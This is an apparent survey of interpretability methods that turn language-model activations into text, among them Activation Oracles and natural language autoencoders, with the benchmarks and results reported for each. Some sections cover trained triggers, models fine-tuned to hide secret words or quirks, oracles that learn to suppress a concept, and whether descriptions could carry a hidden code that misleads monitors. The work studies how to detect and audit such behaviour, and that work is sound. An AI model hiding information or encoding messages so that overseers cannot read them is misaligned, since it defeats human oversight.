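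One test used prompts that leave a fact unstated. For example, the model has to infer "bear" from "The large mammal whose name rhymes with 'chair' appears on the state flag of". For this prompt, the generator produced a sentence about a brown bear on a state flag. At least one of eight generated texts contained the missing word for 50% of the 92 prompts tested. The Jacobian lens ranked the word among its top ten tokens for 21% of prompts at the same layer, while the verbalizer of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mentioned it for 82%, using about four times as many tokens.

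However, the score is for the whole sentence, so a high score doesn't show that the word "bear" is responsible. Much of the similarity might come from the flag or the style of the sentence. Replacing "bear" with another animal and measuring the score again would distinguish between these explanations.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues also trained small weight changes into the model that made it produce certain words after a trigger, such as "rage, hate, destroy" after "Norway". Each change had one direction that detected the trigger and another that it added to the residual stream. When the trigger was an ordinary topic, 85% of the texts generated from the added direction contained one of the hidden words, and 69% of those generated from the detecting direction named the topic. When the trigger was a three-digit code, none of the texts named the code.

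The generator also failed on 6.5% of sparse autoencoder features, each of which stayed inactive in all 64 attempts. Rare features and features that depend on position were harder. The failure rate was 29% for features related to lists and tables, compared with 0.1% for those related to topics. A single direction may not contain enough information about the context in which the harder features are active. If so, other verbalizers should also fail more often on them.

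The generated texts are also too similar to each other, because the generator is trained on a reward that favours the single best match. Inversion relies on more varied samples. Feature descriptions based on the generated texts covered only 38% of the other texts that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on existing text.

### Gist, detail and invented names

A single activation often allows only a rough reconstruction of the text, so it's useful to know which parts of the reconstruction are reliable. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), one model reconstructs a text of up to 64 tokens from its last-token activation. A second model, given only the reconstruction, then answers one question about the text's gist and one about a detail.

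The first model initially learned to reproduce 165,760 texts, including encyclopedia articles, news, scientific papers and chat messages. This treats every token as equally important. Zhao and colleagues then sampled eight reconstructions for each activation and scored them by

R = 0.35 G + 0.35 D + 0.30 A

where G and D measure whether the reconstruction supports correct answers about gist and detail, and A measures the overlap in names and numbers. They trained the model to prefer a high-scoring reconstruction z⁺ to a low-scoring one z⁻ by minimising

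−log σ(β [log(π(z⁺) / π₀(z⁺)) − log(π(z⁻) / π₀(z⁻))])

Here σ is the logistic function, π is the probability that the model assigns to a text, π₀ is the same probability before the round of training, and β is 0.1. The loss falls when z⁺ becomes more likely relative to z⁻.

With activations from Llama-3.1-8B and a 4-billion-parameter reconstruction model, four rounds raised the gist score from 0.35 to 0.63 and the detail score from 0.43 to 0.62. The best competing method scored 0.45 for gist and 0.53 for detail. Training only on the preferred reconstructions had little effect, so the contrast with worse ones seems essential.

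Scores generally rose with depth, and early layers were much harder to read. This reflects the readout more than the information available, because in theory the last-token activation determines the whole prompt at every layer. Scores kept rising towards the last layers for some types of text and levelled off in the middle layers for others.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Qwen3-32B judged the answers both during training and in the main evaluation, so training may have adapted the reconstructions to that judge. In a smaller experiment with one round of training, the gist and detail scores rose by 0.08 and 0.07, but the overlap in names and numbers did not improve (0.232 before and 0.228 after). Some of the "detail" questions are about theme or tone, which a reconstruction can get right without any specific facts. In the four-round experiment, training also increased the share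 of highly repetitive outputs from 1.5% to 37%.

To measure invented details directly, Zhao and colleagues used 250 one-sentence summaries of medical cases, which were unlike anything in the training data. They used a different judge to score the complaints and findings, and fixed rules to score the rest. The table compares their method with three verbalizers trained to answer questions about activations.

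| | Before preference training | After four rounds | Other verbalizers | Answers without any text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 0% | 3% | 1–9% | 0% |
| Invented name | 6% | 10% | 87–99% | 0% |
| Age within two years | 49% | 27% | 32–39% | 20% |
| Correct sex | 96% | 70% | 99–100% | 70% |
| Main complaint | 38% | 51% | 46–52% | 11% |
| Additional finding | 11% | 12% | 1–4% | 0% |

The new method produces far fewer invented names, mainly because it omits names. Preference training raised the score for the main complaint but lowered the scores for age and sex. The final score for sex was no better than the score from answering without any text. The reward rarely depended on such attributes, so training did little to preserve them.

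These questions are all about what the text contains. A correct answer to a factual question, such as who makes LGA 775, might come from the answering model's own knowledge rather than from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* examines this possibility.

### Concepts that take several tokens

The logit lens and its variants list single tokens, but many facts involve names or phrases that span several tokens. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light (the "event horizon"), and it presumably identifies the object as a black hole first. At layer 24, the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth, but that token could equally be the start of another phrase, such as "black coffee".

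Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, used such tokens as starting points. Their method, Concept Lens, first gives the target model the original prompt and a token such as "black", and lets it complete the phrase in several ways. It then computes a vector for each candidate C from a fixed text, which tells the model to remember the concept and continues with "The capital of France is Paris." The vector is

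v(C) = sum over t of α(t) (h(t) − μ(t))

where h(t) is the activation at token t of the sentence about Paris, μ(t) is the average activation there, and the weights α(t) are positive and sum to one. Since the sentence is always the same, differences between these vectors come from the concept. The method translates each vector to the layer being read and ranks the candidates by their similarity to the original activation.

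To check the vectors, the researchers split 500 single-token words in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port". The vector from the two parts was closest to the direction of the original word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. Averaging the directions of the parts identified the original word in at most 66.8% of cases.

On 2,400 prompts with an unstated intermediate concept, Concept Lens ranked the right concept in its top ten in 36.6% of cases, averaged over five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. With R-lens, a variant of the Jacobian lens that works better in early layers, this rose to 54.5%. The test was generous, since the concept could appear in the top ten at any layer in a chosen range, but random rankings would have succeeded in less than 0.1% of cases. Most failures happened because the method never proposed the right concept. When the researchers added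 it to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases. Some failures may not be errors, because a model may find the answer without representing the intermediate concept that a person would use.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the method reads the concept from the activation or from the prompt, which the proposal step can access. They kept the candidates and their vectors fixed and replaced the activation with one from a paired prompt about a different concept. The ranking shifted towards the second prompt's concept, so it depends on the activation, but this does not show that the model uses the concept.

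They edited the activations by removing the component along the original concept's vector and adding the paired concept's vector, leaving the prompt unchanged. With the R-lens version, the paired prompt's answer entered the top ten and the original answer dropped out in 19% (Qwen3.6-27B) to 59% (Llama-3.3-70B) of trials, compared with at most 1.6% when they added random vectors of the same size.

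Removing the original concept without adding another pushed the original answer out of the top ten in 57% to 70% of trials. The models therefore seem to depend on these directions for many of the prompts. But the random vectors controlled only for adding a concept, so some of the effect of removal could be general damage.

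## Facts about invented people: whose knowledge a verbalizer reports

A verbalizer that names Intel as the maker of LGA 775 may have read that fact from the activation, or it may have recovered only the name "LGA 775" and supplied "Intel" from its own weights. In the second case, which researchers call text inversion, the verbalizer reconstructs the input text and answers from that text alone, so its answer would not be evidence of what the target model knows.

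Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tried to separate the two cases in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, first posted in September 2025. Their main test uses invented people, so a verbalizer can't know anything about them in advance.

### How a verbalizer receives an activation

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training if the target model and the verbalizer are copies of the same model. Suppose the target model reads "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin,". The researcher stores the activation at the last token and gives the verbalizer the prompt "The official currency of x". The researcher then replaces the activation at "x" with the stored vector, and the verbalizer continues the text. This is ordinary activation patching, except that the purpose is to read the vector.

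Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer on LatentQA, a set of questions and answers about activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced both in 2024. The activations come from conversations in which a system prompt (instructions that precede the user's message) tells an assistant, for example, to talk like a pirate, and a question might be about the assistant's tone. LIT inserts the activations from every position in one layer of the target model into the verbalizer's first layer, adds the question after them, and adjusts the verbalizer's weights so that it gives the right answer.

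### A benchmark that text alone can solve

Earlier work had evaluated both methods on well-known facts, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a product's maker. Li and colleagues repeated the evaluation on six such relations, with Llama-3.1-8B as both target and verbalizer. For comparison, they gave Llama the original text and the question but no activations.

They also trained inverters, models that reconstruct the input text from activations, on 8.8 million passages. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the question from the reconstruction. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six relations.

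| What the answering model receives | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original text | 0.64 |
| Activations at all positions (LIT) | 0.64 |
| Text reconstructed from all positions | 0.64 |
| One activation (Patchscopes, 32 attempts) | 0.38 |
| One activation (Patchscopes, one attempt) | 0.10 |
| Text reconstructed from one activation | 0.31 |

With activations from all positions, the reconstructions were nearly word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences. This is unsurprising, since SIPIT can recover a prompt exactly from such activations. With only the last activation, the best score was 13. These reconstructions often kept the structure of the text but changed the details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

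The target and the verbalizer encode the same facts, so the benchmark can't show whether LIT works by text inversion, even though the scores match. LIT did beat the text-only baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76), but that may be because its answers are shorter. Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, and chat models often take longer than that to give the answer.

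Patchscopes results also vary a lot between runs. When Li and colleagues processed the same prompts one after another instead of in parallel, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

One remedy is to use a verbalizer whose knowledge differs from the target's. Li and colleagues tried this by training a Ministral model to read Llama's activations, but its accuracy with LIT was at most 0.20 on any relation. For example, it answered Japan when asked for paella's country of origin. They therefore kept the two models similar and changed what the target knew.

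### PersonaQA

PersonaQA is a dataset about 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. In the original version, the attributes suit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. PersonaQA-Shuffled redistributes the attributes, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In PersonaQA-Fantasy, even the names and attributes are made up, as with Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and likes Zephyrball.

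Li and colleagues used other language models to help write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, then fine-tuned a separate target model on each version. The verbalizers never saw these texts. In the test, the target model read only "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbalizer had to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for x".

| Version | Method | Country | Music | Sport | Board game |
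|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Text only | 36% | 9% | 22% | 11% |
| | Patchscopes | 17% | 37% | 40% | 42% |
| | LIT | 72% | 33% | 29% | 42% |
| Shuffled | Text only | 2% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| | Patchscopes | 9% | 10% | 24% | 27% |
| | LIT | 3% | 6% | 8% | 1% |
| Fantasy | All three | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT's accuracy on countries falls from 72% to 3% in the shuffled version. Li and colleagues then scored LIT's answers about the shuffled target against the original attributes, which that target had not learned from its biographies. The countries matched 94% of the time because LIT was producing the country that the name suggests.

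Li and colleagues attribute these answers to the verbalizer's own knowledge. But the target model started out as an ordinary Llama, so its activations at "Mohammad Aziz" may also contain an association with Pakistan that the fine-tuning didn't erase. If so, LIT could have read that association correctly and missed only the new fact.

The fantasy version avoids this problem because no model associates Gravos Brixuna with Veloria before fine-tuning. The target had learned the facts reasonably well, recalling from 50% of them for board games to 92% for music genres when Li and colleagues prompted it directly. Both verbalizers still scored zero on all six attributes.

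However, a model that can recall a favourite drink when asked may not retrieve it while reading "My name is Gravos Brixuna". To test whether the attributes could be decoded at all, Li and colleagues made a larger version with 200 people and at most ten values per attribute. They trained linear probes on the last-token activations of 160 people and tested them on the other 40. The probes averaged 25% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten equally common values. The facts seem to have been only weakly decodable, so the zeros probably make the verbalizers look worse than they are. Verbalizers in the fantasy test also had to produce names they had never encountered, which is harder than choosing from a list.

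### Facts that the target never learned

Li and colleagues next trained the verbalizer on biographies of the same 160 people and tested it on the other 40. LIT now averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35%. They conclude that a verbalizer may need the same knowledge as the model it reads. But this verbalizer was never trained on the 40 test people, so it can't have memorized their attributes. It may instead have learned which values were possible, which would make its guesses much more accurate.

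The reverse test is more convincing. The verbalizer had learned about the fantasy world, but the target was an ordinary Llama that had not. A verbalizer that reported only the target's knowledge would score zero. LIT averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%, slightly more than when the target did know the facts. These correct answers must have come from the verbalizer, from memory or by guessing.

Lucky guesses are a particular problem with Patchscopes because of how researchers score it. Li and colleagues followed earlier work and inserted each activation into each of the verbalizer's 32 layers in turn, which gives 32 answers. They counted the result as correct if any of these contained the right word. If each answer independently has a probability p of being right by chance, the probability of at least one hit is

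1 − (1 − p)³²

which is 28% for p = 0.01. The answers aren't really independent, but the formula shows how quickly small chances add up. There are also only so many well-known sports and board games, and these were the attributes on which Patchscopes did best in the shuffled version.

Most of Patchscopes' apparent success was luck. Li and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama the same questions 32 times, with different random seeds and no activations. It found the right sport and the right board game in 19% of cases each, compared with 24% and 27% for Patchscopes.

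LIT's answer can also come from the question. For the New Zealand coin, Li and colleagues added to the question that the official currency "must be" the shekel, and LIT answered that it was. When they suggested the forint less firmly, LIT corrected the suggestion to the New Zealand dollar.

### Activation Oracles

In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, gave a more optimistic answer. They kept the LatentQA approach but trained their verbalizers, which they call Activation Oracles, on a wider range of tasks. The training set has about a million examples:

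- 64,000 LatentQA questions about system prompts
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive
- 600,000 passages for which the oracle has to predict the tokens before or after those whose activations it receives

The last task needs no labels, so researchers can create as many examples as they like.

An oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, followed by the question. After the oracle's second layer, its own activation h at a placeholder becomes

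h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

where v is the activation from the target model. The target contributes only a direction, scaled to the length of h, and the oracle keeps its own activation as well. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced h at this layer instead, the activations at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

Each oracle learned from the activations of an ordinary chat model. Karvonen and colleagues then tested it, without further training, on copies of the model that they or others had fine-tuned. The facts added by fine-tuning were in neither the input text nor the oracle's training data.

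PersonaQA wasn't public, so the researchers rebuilt the shuffled version with 100 invented people. On the three open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for the full oracle. Accuracy reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, but the broader training made no clear difference on that model.

These scores are low, but the fine-tuned target models' own knowledge was also fragile. They answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50%. For Llama and Qwen, the oracle did better on the yes-or-no questions than the model whose activations it read.

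Some of the 14% may still be guesswork. An untrained verbalizer is a weak baseline because it is also worse at answering questions in general. A stricter test would run the trained oracle on the original model's activations, which can't contain the invented facts, and subtract its score there.

### Secret words

A test with secret words has a better built-in control. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about one secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without ever using it. Each target model was prompted to reveal its word, and the oracle received the activations with the question "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals.

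Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) that without activations, the oracle would receive the same input for all 20 words and could be right at most 5% of the time. The text doesn't contain the word, so text inversion can't explain the result either. This is good evidence that an oracle can recover something a target model learned in fine-tuning, though one word that affects a model's whole behaviour may be much easier to read than someone's favourite drink.

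Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same prompt. For a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, the oracle identified the subject of the fine-tuning from the difference on a prompt asking for a joke about a barista and a physicist. Over six such models, an auditing agent that used the oracle averaged 2 out of 5, the score for naming the subject without detecting any problem with the advice. An existing method did equally well but needed tuning for each task.

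### Vague answers and invented details

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the released oracles for Qwen3 models on new tasks, mostly about the model's reasoning. A judge model rated 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic, and more specific answers were often wrong. For example, while the target model was working on arrangements of plates around a table, the oracle's answer mentioned the letters in "BANANA", which were unrelated to the problem.

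Much of the oracle's training consists of predicting nearby tokens, so text inversion is a natural way for it to succeed. Jakkli and colleagues therefore looked for tasks where nearby text would not help. In one, they gave the target model problems that were either complete or missing a key number. They collected 54 phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in its reasoning in both cases, so that the activations came from identical tokens in different contexts. For 53 of the phrases, the oracle gave the same verdict in both contexts, and it never identified the missing information.

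In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model wrote it. It kept producing numbers such as 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8,369.

The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to backtrack in the middle of a solution. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. After Jakkli and colleagues excluded cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5% remained. They then edited earlier reasoning so that the model backtracked for a different reason, but kept the tokens the same where the oracle read the activations. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before that point. Activations depend on earlier text, so repeating a keyword may still count as reading them, but it adds little to what a person could see in the text.

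The oracle's own knowledge also caused problems. Qwen3 models have learned about politically sensitive events in China but often refuse to discuss them or give false answers. The oracle revealed some of this information, and did so more readily when Jakkli and colleagues gave it no activations. Its training seems to have weakened the censorship in its own weights. The workshop version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that evaluations always include a run without activations.

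The oracle had some successes. When the researchers weakly steered a model towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's text.

### Better training questions

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suspected that LatentQA encourages vagueness because its questions are often about details that may not be recoverable from the activations. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

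On Bauer and colleagues' own benchmark, where 0 is chance, replacing LatentQA with these questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. The score reached 0.435 when they also read five neighbouring layers at once, trained on text the target model had written, and doubled the strength of the injected activations. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, so vagueness is still common. They describe the capability gains as marginal and say the new oracles still hallucinate frequently.

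They also argue that some earlier results were too pessimistic. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, which gives an accuracy near 50% on balanced yes-or-no questions, but the logit of "Yes" relative to "No" can still vary with the right answer. In a test of whether the user's opinion had swayed a model's reasoning, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, while its AUC, which depends only on the ranking of these relative logits, was 0.83.

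This only partly answers Jakkli and colleagues, who reported an AUC of 0.60 on a similar task with just 20 prompts. If they calculated the AUC from plain yes-or-no answers, the bias towards "No" would have lowered their score too. But that bias can't explain the repeated wrong numbers in the arithmetic test.

### How confident should an oracle be?

An oracle that is right a fifth of the time could still be useful if we could tell which of its answers were right. Torrielli and colleagues studied whether this is possible on the secret-word task, using four oracles and 6,000 samples for each method. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

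They compared several ways to obtain a score. The simplest is to ask the oracle for a number from 0 to 100. Another is to sample 20 answers and use the share that agree with the most common one. A third, called forced choice, works if the possible words are known in advance. It computes the probability that the oracle assigns to each word and chooses the word with the highest. The AUC columns show how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 means the score is useless.

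| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, forced choice | AUC, stated number | AUC, agreement | AUC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The confidence an oracle states is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. The Gemma-2-9B oracle gave 100 almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was more confident on average when it was wrong. Agreement between samples is a much better guide. Precision likewise rose from 46.6% to 94.3% when Bauer and colleagues kept only secret words on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, though this left only 19.4% of the cases.

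Forced choice is more accurate and better calibrated than the stated number. Nearly all the wrong free answers contained none of the 20 candidate words, and many were generic words such as "secret" or "password". On these same samples, forced choice picked the right word a third to a half of the time, so the oracle had information about the word that its written answer didn't show. However, someone looking for an unknown secret rarely has a list of 20 candidates.

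### Oracles that learn not to report a concept

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle trained on a fine-tuned model's own activations was not the best oracle for that model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") and trained an oracle on each copy.

The clearest results come from models that gave hints and were fine-tuned only on the secret-word task. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. Some of the tests used activations from the model's own hints, so an oracle could have reconstructed a hint and guessed the word from it. That could inflate all three figures, but it wouldn't explain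 why oracles trained on a model with the same secret did worst.

The failure depends on which word the oracle was trained on rather than on the model it reads. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

A likely reason is that every activation in such an oracle's training carried a trace of the same word, whatever the right answer was, so the oracle could have learned to ignore the trace.

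The information still reached the oracle. Linear probes on a late layer of the oracle identified the secret word far more often than the 20% expected by chance, although the logit lens often ranked the word poorly at the same layer. The probes might have succeeded by recognising which fine-tuned model the activations came from. However, Bersia and Gaintseva also removed the changes training had made to groups of the oracle's layers. Removing those in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the missing word most consistently, which suggests these changes had been suppressing it.

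*Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe…* reports a similar failure for quirks, which are unusual behaviours that researchers train into a model. Oracles trained from a model that already had a quirk rarely identified it. Training the oracle from an earlier version of the model, without the quirk, would avoid the problem, but there may not be such a version for unwanted behaviours that emerge during pretraining.

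## Natural language autoencoders: activations described in text and reconstructed

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns from the activations themselves, whereas Activation Oracles learn from questions with known answers or from nearby text. In an NLA, one model describes an activation in ordinary English, and a second model rebuilds the activation from that description. Both are trained to make the rebuilt vector match the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026 and released NLAs for several open-weight models. Slava Chalnev had independently developed a very similar method.

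The verbalizer isn't asked a question, so its description can mention something that researchers didn't think to look for. But it is trained only to write descriptions from which the vector can be reconstructed, and this can be possible even when a description is partly false.

### Training on the round trip

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token, whose embedding the researchers replace with the activation h, rescaled to a fixed length. The verbalizer then writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor is a second copy of the target model, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate R(z) of the original vector. The loss is the average squared error

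L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

over activations from a large collection of texts and over the descriptions that the verbalizer samples. All activations have length 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Suppose there are only two activations, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their mean is (0.8, 0), and the squared distance of each from the mean is 0.6² = 0.36. If the reconstructions are (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28), each has a squared error of 0.16² + 0.32² = 0.128, so FVE is 1 − 0.128/0.36, or about 0.64. If the verbalizer swapped the two descriptions, each error would be 0.16² + 0.88² = 0.80 and FVE would be about −1.2, which is worse than using the mean as both reconstructions.

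The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through sampled words. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training raises the probability of those that give the smallest reconstruction errors.

Nothing in the loss requires z to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text while FVE went up. To prevent this, the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to predict the activations from the summaries. This warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the warm-start style, then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku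 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

To check whether the two models had developed a hidden code within readable English, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the words mean.

### Themes, names and quotations

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the target model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations into claims and compare each with the text. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study from the MATS research programme in summer 2026, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations.

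The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true than claims that appeared at only one. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and repeated claims.

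A recurring theme in the descriptions can be enough to explain a strange behaviour. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the answer began, as if the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had a prompt translated into English but a response left in the original language, and they found such examples. These examples are independent evidence, so this case is stronger than a plausible description alone.

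All these percentages are for claims about the text, which anyone can check. Nobody has comparable figures for claims about what the target model does with the text.

### Deleting and flipping claims

It would be convenient if the reconstructor could tell true claims from false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim c at a time and measuring

cost(c) = ‖h − R(z without c)‖² − ‖h − R(z)‖²

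On average, deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim about a related subject raised it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. But both trends were noisy for individual texts, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims.

This is unsurprising, because how much deleting a claim worsens the reconstruction depends on how much its wording helps to rebuild the vector. A made-up quotation from a Korean king still moves the reconstruction towards Korean history, so deleting it can make the reconstruction worse. Deleting a true claim may have no effect if another sentence conveys the same information.

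In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing them with false alternatives instead of deleting them. Only about 2% were grounded, meaning the replacement made the reconstruction clearly worse. This is a lower bound, because a control recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions had little effect on the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it. The reconstructor therefore seems to depend on the gist of a description and very few of its specifics.

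The activation itself may be part of the problem. Dingeto's probes were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the gist. A detail that is hard for a probe to decode is probably hard for a verbalizer to report too.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

The reconstructor can also turn an edited description into an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. Earlier work had found that Haiku 3.5 plans this rhyme in advance.

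The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the activation at the line break:

Δ = R(z edited) − R(z),  h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

With α at 0.5 or above, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the steering works about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

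They also tried replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier study had located the planning. The choice of layer may therefore explain some of the failures in Opus.

The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the vector might just promote that word wherever it is added. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt gave Opus 4.6 a formula that rewards even numbers, the user asked for an odd number, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at a single token of the system prompt and steered with the difference. Odd answers became much more common, and a random vector had a smaller effect. Neither "reward" nor "penalty" is a possible answer,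 so promoting a word can't explain the change. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Both experiments show that directions built from descriptions can change the output in the predicted way. They are weaker evidence that the original description was right, because the reconstructor can turn any text into a vector. A useful control would be to make the same "rabbit" to "mouse" edit in a description that was not generated from this activation. If that worked equally well, the steering would be little evidence of what the verbalizer had extracted from the activation.

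### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction is the wrong test because training rewards a description only for being sufficient (picking out the right activation), not for being faithful (saying true things about the activation's role).

In their example, the description is that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. If so, deleting the second half, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the edit changed the reconstruction. An intervention could distinguish these explanations, because they predict different effects on the output.

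*How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two NLAs trained on Qwen2.5-7B and shows how far the score can diverge from the accuracy of the descriptions. One NLA had the usual warm start, while the other learned from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in the resulting descriptions.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after training | Claims judged true after warm start | Claims judged true after training |
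|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstruct activations almost equally well, although one's descriptions contain about ten times as many true claims. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly. An NLA trained only on the summaries' final paragraph, which describes the end of the text, still reached an FVE of 0.67. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA's descriptions less truthful.

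Training does remove some nonsense. When the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training won't necessarily remove it.

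Denamganaï (2026) proves the objection in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "rabbit" and "mouse" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back. Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a human reader would think the descriptions of rabbits were about mice, and vice versa. So even a perfect reconstruction score can't guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean.

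Denamganaï also measured what a reader can learn in practice. For each of about 100 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts and up to eight rivals to each, with one or two false details. A second language model then had to pick the true account with the help of the NLA's description. The score was

gain = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A is the share of rivals ranked below the true account and A₀ is the same share when the description comes from another conversation. If A₀ is 0.56 and A is 0.615, the gain is about 12%. That was the result for Qwen2.5-7B, and Gemma-3-12B reached about 25%. With the transcript instead of the description, the gain was between 92% and 100%. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from.

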